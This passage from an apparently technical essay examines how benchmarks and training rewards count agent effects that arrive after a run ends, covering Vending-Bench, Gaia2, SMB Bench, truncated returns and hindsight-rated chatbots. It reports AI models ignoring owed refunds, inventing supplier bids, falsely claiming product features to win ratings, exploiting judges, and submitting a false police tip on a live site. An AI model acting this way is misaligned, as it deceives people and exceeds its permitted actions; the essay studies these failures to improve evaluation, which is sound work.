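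The simulation also leaves out events that nobody thought of. The default assumption in Shanahan's event calculus is that no unexpected events occur and that actions have no unexpected effects. A play-out relies on the same assumption, although its user may not notice. If the queue omits the annual insurance premium due on Thursday, the predicted balance is wrong even if every rule about payments is correct.

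People are harder to simulate than a bank because the bank follows written rules, while no document specifies whether a customer will dispute a charge or what a manager will do with a report. An evaluator can assign each response a probability or have another language model play the customer, but the result then describes the simulated customer and may not hold for real ones. For rare events with serious consequences, it is safer to report the condition under which harm occurs, such as refunds above 200 euros, than an unchecked probability.

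Some prediction errors can be corrected as the real events happen. *Time, Concurrency, and Processes* includes a program that calculates a timetable for a coffee delivery robot. Because a real robot is unlikely to keep to the exact times, the text suggests that it read its clock after each action and recalculate the rest of the timetable. The evaluator can similarly check on Tuesday whether the email went out, enter the actual result and simulate the remaining queue again. They can also follow a random sample of runs to the end and compare the predictions with what happened. If the simulation predicted an overdraft in 2 of 50 sampled runs and the bank recorded 6, the evaluator should find out what the queue was missing before relying on the other predictions.

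## How benchmarks and training rewards count what falls after the end

Every scoring rule assigns a weight to later effects, even if its designers never considered them. A rule based only on the state when the agent stops gives them zero weight. Other benchmarks keep a simulated clock running after the agent stops, or deduct expected later losses from the score. The choice matters even more in training, where the score becomes the reward and the agent learns to do whatever raises it.

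### The final database

τ-bench, the set of customer service tasks on which Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C, compares databases. When the conversation is over, a program compares the shop's or airline's database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. It also checks that the agent's replies contained any information the customer needed. A run passes only if it meets both conditions.

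Under such a check, the billing agent's scheduled payment is one row in a table, and the agent passes if the row matches the expected one. This catches a wrong amount or account number on Monday, before any money moves. But the simulation doesn't run to Thursday, so an overdraft can't affect the score. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gaia2* that the environments in τ-bench and most similar benchmarks change only when the agent acts.

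Pending effects count only if the database records them. If the database includes a table of scheduled jobs, an unwanted nightly job will fail the run. The refund webhook is stored with the payment provider, so if the benchmark leaves out the provider's records, a run with the webhook gets the same score as one without it.

### A closing balance

*AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate vending machines, notes that evaluations often end with a completed task or sale, although a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long afterwards. Benchmarks in which an agent runs a business therefore mostly score the financial result of a long simulated period. Most consequences then arrive before the end, but those of decisions made in the last few days may not.

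*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) has agents run a simulated vending machine business. The agent emails suppliers to order products, which arrive a few days later. The score is the business's net worth at the end, which is the sum of cash in hand, cash still in the machine, and the wholesale value of unsold products in storage or in the machine. This sum leaves out goods in transit, so if an agent pays $200 for drinks that will arrive after the end, its score falls by $200, although the business has lost nothing. If the drinks arrive just before the end, the score stays the same, even if nobody will ever buy them.

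In the run with the highest net worth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept ordering new products instead of refilling the machine from its storage. Backlund and Petersson treat this as a sign of mismanagement, but the scoring rule didn't penalise it because the surplus counted at full purchase price. In another run, the same model confused a call event with an effect event by treating its orders as delivered before they had arrived. It tried to restock the machine with products it didn't have and eventually decided to close the business.

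The final net worths were also measured after different lengths of simulated time. Each run stopped after 2,000 messages, but some tools took five simulated minutes and others five hours, so the final day depended on which tools the model used.

The current version runs for a full simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, its only headline score is the agent's money balance on the last day. Unsold stock and open orders now add nothing to the score. The best strategy near the end is therefore to stop ordering and sell the remaining stock, which would be a poor way to run a business that was going to stay open.

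Version 2 also includes customers who demand refunds, and any refund the agent hasn't paid by the end is still in its balance. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 reached a mean final balance of $11,182, a record at the time, while ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. The model also invented supplier bids and broke agreements with rival agents, so the balance doesn't show how much of the profit came from unpaid refunds.

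### Commitments on a simulated clock

Gaia2 tests agents on a simulated phone with 12 apps. Its clock keeps running and other events can happen while the model reasons. A checker takes every action by the agent that changes something and compares it with a list of correct actions. The agent must take every action on the list with the right tools and arguments, within a time window, and after any actions it depends on.

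In one task, the agent asks several colleagues who should order a cab, and orders one itself if nobody has replied after three minutes. The agent is still active when the three minutes are up, so the benchmark can score an event that would otherwise fall after the run. A slow agent will miss short deadlines however capable it is. GPT-5, a 2025 model, had the best overall score with high reasoning effort, 42.1%, but scored 0% on the timed tasks. When Froger and colleagues stopped the clock while it reasoned, its score on those tasks rose to 34.4%.

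Gaia2 still scores the agent's tool calls, so an agent that orders the cab in the right minute passes whether or not the cab would have come. The underlying platform could support scoring later effects. *ARE* (2025), which introduced the platform, describes events that change the simulated world without any action by the agent. The platform also allows checks at scheduled times. An evaluator could therefore have the simulated bank execute the 4,800-euro payment on Thursday and check the account afterwards.

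*ReLiveGym* covers weeks instead of minutes. It replays real news, market prices, company filings and social media posts, and scores each of the agent's commitments together with its time. The rules differ between its eight tasks:

| Task | What the agent commits to | When it earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| Broker account | A protective order after each trade and a funding instruction after each demand for more collateral | If the order comes within two hours and the instruction within four, with one check at each deadline |
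| Company filings | Entering each new filing in a web form | If the entry is correct when the stock exchange next opens |
| Popular posts | Recommending posts that will have at least 50 comments after 24 hours | Full credit at the moment of posting, falling to zero after six hours |
| Settled questions | Claiming that events have already decided a question | Full credit at the right moment, less for early or late claims |
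| Forecasts | A probability for each question | According to its average accuracy for as long as the question is open |

Scoring can penalize early claims more than late ones. For settled questions, a correct claim earns a credit of e^(−*h*/12) if it comes *h* hours early and e^(−*h*/48) if it comes *h* hours late. A correct claim therefore earns about 14% of full credit if it is a day early and about 61% if it is a day late.

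Some outcomes are still unknown when the simulated weeks end. The forecasting task has 60 questions, but its score covers only the 35 that were resolved within its 31 days. Excluding the other 25 avoids guessing their outcomes, but it is a form of right-censoring. The score measures the agent's forecasts only on the questions that resolved sooner, and those that take longer may be harder.

### How an agent wakes itself up

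An agent that works intermittently for weeks has to be active at the right moments. *ReLiveGym* compares three ways to arrange this. With "sleep", the agent chooses how long to pause, then continues. With "watcher", the agent writes a program that waits for a condition and then returns control to the model. With "cron", the agent starts on a fixed schedule and can add its own wake-ups.

The table shows mean scores for two models on two tasks. Filing scores are the percentage of filings entered correctly and on time. A forecasting score of 100 would be perfect, and a score of 0 is no better than always forecasting the overall share of questions that resolve to "yes".

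| Model and task | Sleep | Watcher | Cron |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 luna, filings | 10.0 | 76.2 | 61.4 |
| GPT-5.6 terra, filings | 23.3 | 70.9 | 83.1 |
| GPT-5.6 luna, forecasts | 15.0 | 31.7 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.6 terra, forecasts | 16.6 | 34.2 | −5.4 |

On the filing task, agents that used "sleep" sometimes skipped entire days. On the forecasting task, agents woke most often under "cron" and kept making their forecasts more certain, which produced many confident errors. A model's spending explained little of the difference in scores.

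These averages are rough because each combination had only three to six runs, and differences between repeated runs of the same combination were the largest source of variation on every task. The comparison also doesn't isolate the agent's own scheduling, because the researchers set the basic "cron" schedule and the agent couldn't remove it. Some of the advantage on filings may come from that schedule.

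An evaluator can't assume that an agent's score will hold under another scheduler, and it may not hold in later weeks either. One Claude Haiku 4.5 agent delivered a daily digest normally for a week, slept for three weeks, and tried to deliver the remaining digests on the last day. An evaluator who scored it after the first week would have passed it.

### SMB Bench: acting on delayed losses

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) presents SMB Bench, a simulation built around effects that arrive weeks after a decision. Over a 90-day quarter, the agent buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler that sells to walk-in shoppers and to six restaurants and caterers with regular orders. Each morning, the agent starts a new conversation with only its notebook and the company's records, then orders stock and updates its notes.

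If the warehouse can't fill a regular customer's order, the agent can buy the missing goods at a local market for about 2.5 times the wholesale price. Otherwise the customer receives less than they ordered. In some quarters, customers who receive too little gradually order less, and the wholesaler loses two-thirds of their business after three weeks of 10% shortfalls.

The researchers created six businesses and ran each under three conditions:

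- In a normal quarter, shortfalls don't affect later orders.
- In a customer-loss quarter, they do.
- In a supplier-shock quarter, they do, and the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable for orders placed from day 21.

The agent sees the same information on the first day in all three conditions, so the first day's records can't explain any later difference in its behavior.

Sixteen models attempted each of the 18 tasks three times, which gave 859 scored runs after five technical failures. The main comparison was a simple program with a fixed rule: each morning it ordered enough stock to cover expected demand until delivery, plus a buffer of a day and a half. It made an average profit of $6,412. Only three models averaged more: Claude Fable 5.2 made $7,275, Gemini 4 Carbon made $7,703, and the best of them, GPT-6 Astra, made $7,749. A more elaborate program based on wholesalers' practices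 made $10,795. The weakest model lost $8,667.

Bansal and colleagues examined nine of the models in more detail, using the 323 quarters in which shortfalls drove customers away. In 69 of them (21.4%), the agent wrote down a link between falling orders and its own earlier shortfalls. It also extended protection to all six customers within three mornings of the note in only 12 of the 323 quarters (3.7%). Grok 4.7 recorded the link in 26 runs but never acted on it in time, and the affected customers' orders fell by more than 80%.

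The 3.7% understates how many customers had protection, because some agents arranged it without waiting for evidence. By day 14 of the customer-loss quarters, Gemini 4 Argon was protecting all regular orders and GPT-6 Astra was protecting 93.5% of them, so these agents had little left to correct.

None of the nine models increased its protection clearly more in the customer-loss quarters, when customers reacted to shortfalls, than in the normal quarters, when shortfalls had no later consequences. Claude Fable 5.1 increased its protection by 13.2 percentage points between day 14 and day 88 of the customer-loss quarters, but by 25.6 points in the normal quarters. The first increase alone therefore doesn't show that the model was learning from customers' reactions.

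Agents often failed to follow their own notes in other ways too. In 107 of 136 cases where an agent wrote down a demand forecast, it stocked less than 60% of that amount. For some shortages, the researchers replayed the quarter with the orders the agent's notes had called for, and the result improved by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

The researchers screened 42 candidate delayed effects and kept those that caused noticeable damage in at least four of the six businesses, so the tasks aren't a random sample of business problems. The results show how agents handle damaging delayed effects, but not how often agents would encounter them.

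### A reserve for what happens after day 90

The grader calculates profit once, after the last day, as the change in the value of the business. This value includes two estimates of what would happen next. The closing write-down treats unsold stock as waste if expected demand can't use it before it expires. If earlier shortfalls have reduced regular orders, the customer-demand reserve deducts 30% of the price of the orders that the business is expected to lose over the next 28 days. The grader also deducts pending refunds and claims.

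An invented example shows why the reserve is necessary. A restaurant orders $1,000 of produce a day. In the final week, the wholesaler is short of $100 worth of produce a day, at the prices the restaurant pays. The agent can buy the missing produce locally for $150 a day, or deliver too little and pay the restaurant 5% of the shortfall, $5 a day, as compensation. Suppose a week of short deliveries leads the restaurant to order $100 a day less from then on.

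| Last week's shortfall | Buy the missing goods | Deliver too little |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from the missing goods | $700 | $0 |
| Local purchases | −$1,050 | $0 |
| Compensation | $0 | −$35 |
| **Result without a reserve** | **−$350** | **−$35** |
| Reserve: 28 days × $100 × 30% | $0 | −$840 |
| **Result with the reserve** | **−$350** | **−$875** |

Without the reserve, the agent scores $315 more by disappointing the restaurant. With it, the agent scores $525 less.

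Writing down unsold stock can also change which run wins. In one comparison, Bansal and colleagues let a model finish the same quarter several times. In the attempt with the highest operating gain, $7,135, the model ordered almost 3.5 tonnes of produce in the last five days. After deductions, including $808 for unsold stock, that attempt's profit was $6,276, less than the $6,576 of the earlier run it had to beat.

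The end of the quarter still affects behaviour. One agent planned in its notes to buy nothing on the last day, because anything that arrived later would be worthless at closing. A real wholesaler would need those deliveries to fill its shelves the next morning.

### Training an agent on the rest of the quarter

Bansal and colleagues also trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, on this score. They took recorded runs of stronger models on four of the businesses, restored the simulation to a morning between days 60 and 85, and had Qwen finish the quarter from there four times. A continuation earned a reward of 1 if it completed the quarter with a higher profit than the recorded run, and 0 otherwise.

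After four rounds of training, the researchers tested the model on a business they had kept out of development. The trained and untrained versions each ran it for 12 quarters with the same instructions.

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit per quarter | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |
| Times per quarter it withdrew protection from customers | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters with a loss above $10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |

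The average gain was $1,489, with a standard error of $1,133. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −$700 to $3,700, so the training may not have raised profit. The trained version also had the higher average on the business used for development, but only because one untrained run failed and received a fixed score of −$25,000. Among completed quarters there, the untrained version did slightly better, though the difference was again within the margin of error.

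The fall in withdrawn protection is more striking than the gain in profit. However, the instructions told both versions of the model to protect every customer from the first day, a rule the researchers had derived from earlier runs. Training made the model follow this rule more consistently, but the experiment doesn't show that the model learned to discover delayed losses by itself.

The trained model consistently avoided one delayed loss but hadn't learned to prepare for it cheaply. It kept too little stock and spent $11,868 a quarter on local emergency purchases, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra.

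### A return that stops at scoring time

In reinforcement learning, the return is the total reward that an agent tries to maximise. Li and colleagues use the standard definition for a fixed period, in which the return is the expected value of:

*J* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + … + γ^(*T*−1) *r*_(*T*−1)

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, *T* is the number of steps that count, and γ is a number up to 1 that can give later rewards less weight. The sum stops at *T* even if a payment is still queued. If an action brings a benefit *b* before *T* and a harm *c* after it, the return includes only *b*, however large *c* is.

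Suppose the billing agent earns 1 point for scheduling a payment on Monday and loses 5 points if the money reaches the wrong recipient on Thursday. Checking the account number costs 0.1 points. Without a check, one payment in five goes wrong. With γ set to 1, the average returns are:

| | Cut off on Monday | Counted until Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 1 | 1 − 5/5 = 0 |
| Check | 0.9 | 0.9 |

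Training on Monday's return teaches the agent to skip the check.

In an early experiment, Bansal and colleagues rewarded a model for its onion-restocking decisions one morning at a time. The rewards rose during training, but profit over the full 90 days fell. A large onion order can look good on the morning it is placed but use up cash needed for other products, fill the storage rooms or spoil days later. The researchers then switched to scoring complete continuations up to the last day.

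### Tasks that end and tasks that someone cuts off

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes a task that really ends from one that a researcher merely stops. A chess game has no further moves after checkmate, so there is nothing left to count. But a simulated walking robot that a researcher stops after 1,000 steps to begin a new attempt could have kept walking.

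A learning program that treats the time limit as a real end will record almost no future reward for a robot walking steadily at step 999, but a great deal for a robot in the same position at step 10. If the program's input doesn't include the time, it can't tell these cases apart and is trained on contradictory values for the same position.

The remedy depends on why the limit exists. If it is part of the task, as in a timed exam, the agent should know how much time is left. If it exists only for the researcher's convenience, the program should add an estimate of the missing rewards at the cut:

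*J* + γ^*T* *V*(*s*_*T*)

*V*(*s*_*T*) is the expected total of later rewards from *s*_*T*, the state in which the run stopped. Pardo and colleagues used the term partial-episode bootstrapping for adding this value to the rewards already earned. In the payment example, an unchecked payment has a one-in-five chance of losing the agent 5 points, so its *V* on Monday is −1. Adding this to the 1 point already earned gives 0, and the agent learns to check.

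The billing agent doesn't quite match either case, because the consequences of its work continue after it finishes on Monday. The usual estimate assumes that the agent will keep acting, so it could rate a wrong payment as almost harmless because the agent could cancel it on Tuesday. If no run will take place on Tuesday, *V* has to reflect what happens when the agent does nothing more. If a supervisor or a later run will review the payment, the estimate can include that review, but it should use the reviewer's actual record of catching mistakes.

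The state also has to include pending effects. If *s*_*T* copies the invoice database but not the scheduler's jobs, two runs that differ only in a harmful nightly job will get the same *V*, however *V* is estimated.

An evaluator can obtain *V* by running the queued effects, by averaging the results of earlier runs that someone followed to the end, or by asking a language model to simulate what comes next. SMB Bench uses formulas its designers wrote, and its reserve and write-down are both parts of the closing value. Elkoussy and Perez's compliance reward makes the simplest assumption, that every duty still open at the end will remain unfulfilled.

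### When the estimate is wrong

The main objection to adding *V* is that an agent trained to maximise an estimate learns to end its run in states that the estimate rates too highly, whether or not they are good.

SMB Bench's reserve can still let an agent raise its score with an action that loses the business money. The reserve charges $8.40 (28 days × 30%) for every dollar of daily orders that the business loses. In the restaurant example, short deliveries save $315 in the last week, so they raise the score if the restaurant's orders fall by less than $37.50 a day. If orders fall by $30 a day, the reserve is $252 and the agent's score rises by $63. If that drop lasts 90 days instead of 28, the business loses $810 at the same 30% rate.

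One version of Vending-Bench values leftover stock at its purchase price, so an agent can overstock without a penalty. The other values it at zero, which rewards an agent for emptying its shelves. Neither valuation depends on what customers would have bought the following week.

Giving failed runs an extreme score can distort training. In another experiment, Bansal and colleagues scored a crashed run at about −$65,000 and rewarded the other attempts from the same morning according to how much better they did. One crash therefore led to high rewards for the rest, including some that had earned over $3,000 less than the recorded run. The share of attempts that finished the quarter fell from 100% to 69%. With the simpler reward of 1 or 0, the share was 94% on the same starting states. The two methods also differed in other ways, so the crash score may not explain the whole gap.

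Language models can be unreliable estimators too. When Froger and colleagues used only a model to judge Gaia2 runs, 53% of the runs it accepted were correct, compared with 99% for their full checker. That model only had to judge what had already happened, and predicting Thursday's effects is harder. Froger and colleagues also found that agents could exploit the judge, so they added checks to guard against this. Similarly, a report from the billing agent assuring the reader that all payments are safe could mislead a model that estimates *V*.

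However, leaving *V* out is also an estimate, because it sets the value of every later consequence to zero. An agent can easily exploit this by delaying bad consequences until after the end. The objection is therefore a reason to test the estimate rather than omit it. As with a play-out, the evaluator can test it on a random sample of fully observed runs, but has to repeat the test during training because the agent's behaviour changes. The estimate should also rely on records that the agent can't edit, such as the bank's list of queued orders.

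In a simulation, the evaluator can observe some of what it would otherwise have to estimate. After day 90, SMB Bench's fixed buying program could run the business for another 28 days before the grader calculates the profit. Lost customers and empty shelves would then reduce actual sales. The agent couldn't make last-minute decisions before the new closing date, so it would affect those 28 days only through the state in which it left the business. The evaluator would still have to estimate what happens after day 118, but less of the agent's score would depend on that estimate.

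## When a person acts on the output later

A simulated business can keep trading after the agent stops because its customers and suppliers follow programmed rules, but the billing agent's report has consequences only when the manager who reads it acts on it. Suppose the report listed one customer as 6,000 euros in arrears, and on Wednesday at 10:00 she stopped that customer's deliveries. If the customer owed nothing, the report caused harm, but the trace shows only that the agent sent it on Monday at 16:12.

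A rule for this effect is harder to write than one for the payment, which has an order number, an amount and a date. The manager may read the report within ten minutes or find it in a folder next spring, and she may forward it to colleagues who appear nowhere in the trace. Her response is an external event that depends on her judgement, and another manager might have phoned the customer first. Even after she stops the deliveries, it may be unclear whether the report was the cause, since she might have stopped them anyway after talking to the sales team. A read receipt would show that she opened the report, but not that she relied on it.

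### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, lists four kinds of unintended actions by its Claude models, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website when the model should not have. Anthropic didn't name the organisations involved, but the Philadelphia police made one case public.

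Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes how Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form for a real case and submitted it without a name or contact details. Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026) quotes the tip, which includes the sentence "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area."

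| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds it in its test logs | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic notifies the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the date of discovery, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* gives the date of notification. The authorities called the delay of over two months "unacceptable", according to One News Page's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

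The known consequences were small. After Anthropic's call, the police found the tip marked as spam in the site's records, and nobody had forwarded it to them. Anthropic rated the real-world impact of all the cases in its report as minimal.

If the tip had reached a detective, the police might have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist. Without contact details, they couldn't have questioned the sender. The claimed sighting might also have increased suspicion of an innocent person who resembled the description, although such a vague tip would probably have carried little weight. None of this happened, but only because of a spam label that neither the model nor Anthropic controlled, so the harmless outcome is poor evidence that the action was safe.

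An evaluator could have judged the call without waiting for any effect. The call permanently violated the rule "the agent never submits a false statement through a real form" on 18 July, and the evidence was already in Anthropic's logs. Discovery took 72 days because of a delay in checking the trace. Tracking effects for longer would not have helped, because the police didn't know about the tip either.

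Stan also mentions a *New York Times* report that Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department form. The department processed none of them, so here too the outcome depended on what the recipient did. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal tests, and according to *Fortune* it is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

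### A customer who believed a chatbot

People also act on what an agent tells them directly. In November 2022, after his grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. He bought his tickets and applied in time, but the airline refused because its policy didn't allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy.

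In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ruled for the customer. To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made it negligently, that he reasonably relied on it, and that he lost money as a result. An evaluator with the transcript and the fare policy could have detected the false statement as soon as the chat ended. The reliance and the loss came later and depended on what Moffatt and the airline did.

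Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers, and that Moffatt could have found the correct policy through the link. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the airline's website was accurate and another was not. It awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it shows the risk of assuming that readers will check an agent's statements against another page.

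### Ratings before and after the outcome

Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A customer who rates a chatbot at the end of a conversation must guess how its advice will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared these immediate ratings with ratings given after a simulated outcome. They call training on the later ratings reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS).

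In the main experiment, a chatbot advises customers in a shop:

1. The customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and a choice of three products. The chatbot can see a table of their features, but the customer can't.
2. The customer asks questions, then buys one product or none.
3. With RLHF, the customer rates the chatbot immediately. With RLHS, the customer first learns how the purchase turned out, for example that the television doesn't have 8K resolution.
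4. The researchers train the chatbot to produce conversations that customers prefer.

During training, a larger language model played the customer and simulated the outcomes. The researchers also calculated each customer's true utility. Buying nothing counts as 0, and buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement counts as −1. For a suitable product, utility is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. A customer who pays 500 dollars when a suitable product costs 400 has a utility of 0.8.

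As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose but true utility fell below zero. In one example, none of the three televisions had 8K resolution, but the resulting chatbot claimed that two did. The chatbot trained with hindsight told the customer that none did.

Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers used that choice to measure regret.

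| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

An evaluator who looked only at the immediate ratings would have found the two chatbots about equally good. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, those ratings had no significant correlation with true utility, so collecting more of them would not have revealed the problem.

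Hindsight training also helped outside the shop. The original model averaged 0.44 on the TrustLLM benchmark's hallucination tasks, which test whether a model invents facts. The model trained on immediate ratings in the shop averaged 0.43, and the model given hindsight training averaged 0.50.

### Why a simulated outcome can help

Let *EU*(*s*, *z*) be the customer's expected utility if the world is in state *s* and the customer's state of mind after the conversation is *z*. The two methods average this quantity over different beliefs about *s*:

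- An immediate rating uses the customer's own beliefs, *b*(*s* | *z*). The chatbot can raise the rating by making the customer too optimistic.
- Hindsight simulation uses the beliefs of a separate model of the world, *P*(*s*). The chatbot can't influence these if the developer keeps the conversation out of that model's input.

The customer's state of mind still affects the hindsight value because it determines what the customer buys. But the chatbot can no longer make a bad purchase look good by describing it well. Liang and colleagues argue that the method works even if the simulated outcomes are partly wrong, because the chatbot cannot make those errors worse.

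That protection is incomplete. As with any estimated reward, training can still exploit the simulator's errors, such as a tendency to overrate expensive televisions. The person giving the rating also remembers the conversation, so a charming chatbot may still get a higher rating.

The outcome in this experiment was also unusually easy to simulate, because a product either met a requirement or didn't, and the buyer found out at once. The manager's decision, by contrast, could affect a customer, a delivery driver and next month's orders. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for processes with several stages. Participants who bought nothing also received no new information, so a chatbot that talked someone out of a good purchase could still get a high second rating.

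With real users, a developer often sees only the conversation. In an analysis of about 1.5 million interactions on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025, Anthropic found severe potential for "reality distortion" in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations. This was the most common severe form of what the company calls disempowerment potential. The figure measures a risk visible in the conversation, not how many users later acted on a false belief or what happened to them.

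### A rule that includes the reader

Engineers who build systems from separate parts use assume-guarantee specifications, in which each part guarantees a result only if its surroundings behave as assumed. An evaluator can treat human readers as part of the agent's surroundings and specify that if they check what the agent tells them to check, a stated kind of harm won't follow.

For the manager's report, the company could divide the work like this:

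- **The agent's part:** every balance in the report matches the company's ledger on Monday at 16:12, unless the agent has marked it "check before acting".
- **The assumption about the reader:** before stopping deliveries, the manager looks up any marked balance in the ledger, and she doesn't stop them if the ledger shows no debt.
- **The guarantee:** she never stops deliveries because of a debt that didn't exist on Monday.

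If the ledger is accurate, the guarantee follows from the other two parts. The evaluator can check the agent's part at 16:15 on Monday, two days before the manager acts. But the agent could satisfy its part by marking every balance, so the company should also limit how many balances the agent can mark.

The guarantee covers only the stated kind of harm. If the customer pays on Tuesday, a report that was correct on Monday is out of date when the manager uses it. To cover this case, the company could require her to look up any balance more than a day old.

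The exact formula matters as well. Let "checked" mean that the manager made the required checks before stopping deliveries, and "owed" that the customer really owed the money on Monday. Two versions look similar:

- □(stopped → checked) → □(stopped → owed)
- □((stopped ∧ checked) → owed)

Under the first version of the rule, if the manager always checks, she never wrongly stops a customer's deliveries. Suppose she makes every check in January but still wrongly stops a customer's deliveries because an unmarked balance was false. The rule is then currently violated, but that can change. If she skips a check in March, the assumption that she always checks becomes false, and the rule is permanently satisfied despite January's mistake. The second version applies to each decision separately, so January's mistake leaves it permanently violated.

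Even the second version can be satisfied when a customer suffers harm:

| Manager checks? | Customer owed money? | Rule for this decision |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Satisfied |
| Yes | No | Violated |
| No | Yes | Satisfied |
| No | No | Satisfied, although she stopped the deliveries wrongly |

An evaluator who reports only the share of satisfied rules could therefore give a perfect score to an agent whose readers never check anything. The evaluator should also report how often the assumption was true and how many customers wrongly lost deliveries.

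### Labels, recipients and corrections

The company can also set rules that don't depend on the manager's judgement, such as requiring every report to carry a label with a reference number, the date of the data and a statement that an agent wrote it. The police tip instead presented the model as a witness.

To correct a report, the company also has to know who received it. If the agent sends a link to a document on the company's server instead of an attachment, the server can record who opens it, and later readers will see the corrected version. Correcting the document won't change a wrong balance that a colleague has already copied into a spreadsheet.

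A correction rule for the manager's report could be: if anyone at the company finds a significant error within 30 days of sending, the company must notify every recorded recipient within four hours, giving the wrong figure and the right one. With hours as the unit, the formula is:

sent → □[0,720] (found → ◇[0,4] corrected)

The formula horizon is 720 + 4 = 724 hours, so a final verdict is possible by 20:12 on the Wednesday 30 days after the run. Finding an error creates an obligation that the company can add to its obligation record.

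If the accounts department finds the error at 11:00 on Tuesday, the four-hour limit means the manager gets the correction by 15:00, before she stops the deliveries at 10:00 on Wednesday. With a 24-hour limit, the correction could arrive at 11:00 on Wednesday, an hour after she stopped them. If the department doesn't find the error until 15:00 on Wednesday, the customer may be without deliveries for nine hours or more even if the company meets the four-hour limit, so the rule can shorten such harm but can't always prevent it.

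A company can also satisfy this rule by never looking for errors. In the Philadelphia case, a time limit that started at discovery would have applied only to the last 9 of the 81 days. The billing company therefore needs a second rule, for example that somebody must compare the report with the ledger within 20 hours:

sent → ◇[0,20] compared

If this comparison catches every error, the manager will have any correction by 16:12 on Tuesday. According to Stan, White House officials said after the Anthropic report that AI companies must notify parties affected by security incidents involving their models. A company can likewise notify them only if it finds the incident.

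### When people don't do what the rule assumes

One objection to including readers in a specification is that assumptions about people are often false. Managers skip checks when they are busy and may check less carefully after a hundred correct reports. Moffatt didn't follow the link to the correct policy. A developer could also write an assumption that makes an agent look safe and then blame the reader for any harm.

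However, evaluators make such assumptions even if they don't write them down. Anyone who passes the billing agent's report on Monday is assuming either that it is accurate or that somebody will catch its errors. The company can test the second assumption once it has stated it. Suppose the manager made 40 decisions to stop deliveries, each based on a marked balance, and the company's records show that she opened the ledger entry first in 28 cases. The assumption was then true at most 70% of the time. If one marked balance in ten is wrong, and she skips checks as often for wrong balances as for correct ones, about 3% of her decisions would be wrong (10% × 30%), whereas the specification alone would have suggested none.

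Opening a ledger entry doesn't prove that she compared the figures, so the company could add known errors to reports in a training exercise and count how many she catches. It would have to repeat the exercise for other readers, and again when the agent improves, because people may check a more reliable agent less often.

The study by Liang and colleagues is also a test of this kind. The high regret rate for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings shows that a shop could not have relied on customers to notice that chatbot's bad advice before they bought.

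If an agent can contact strangers, its developer usually can't observe whether they check what it sends. Anthropic couldn't have tested how detectives in Philadelphia would treat an anonymous tip from a model. A cautious developer assumes that a recipient may believe whatever the agent sends, and so has to restrict the tool call itself, for instance by requiring a person's approval before the agent submits a form on a live website.

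## Settling what is still open after the run

A developer can restrict a tool call only before the agent makes it. By 16:15 on Monday, the billing agent has already handed the payment, the email, the nightly job and the webhook to other systems. For each item, the company can wait, cancel it, transfer it to someone, or let it expire unless someone renews it.

### Waiting

An evaluator who waits keeps the verdict provisional:

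1. They store the verdict with the residual and the open entries from the obligation record.
2. They set a date for the next check and choose the evidence, such as a status query to the bank on Friday.
3. They update the verdict after each check.
4. At the end of the effect horizon, they issue a final verdict if the rule allows one and list anything still open as unobserved.

Waiting works for the payment and the email because both have a last date. The nightly job and the webhook don't, so the evaluator would wait forever without a cut-off. Waiting also doesn't prevent harm. If the payment has the wrong account number, somebody has to act by close of business on Wednesday.

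### Cancelling

Before cancelling an item, the company has to check which obligations the item would have met. It then takes three steps:

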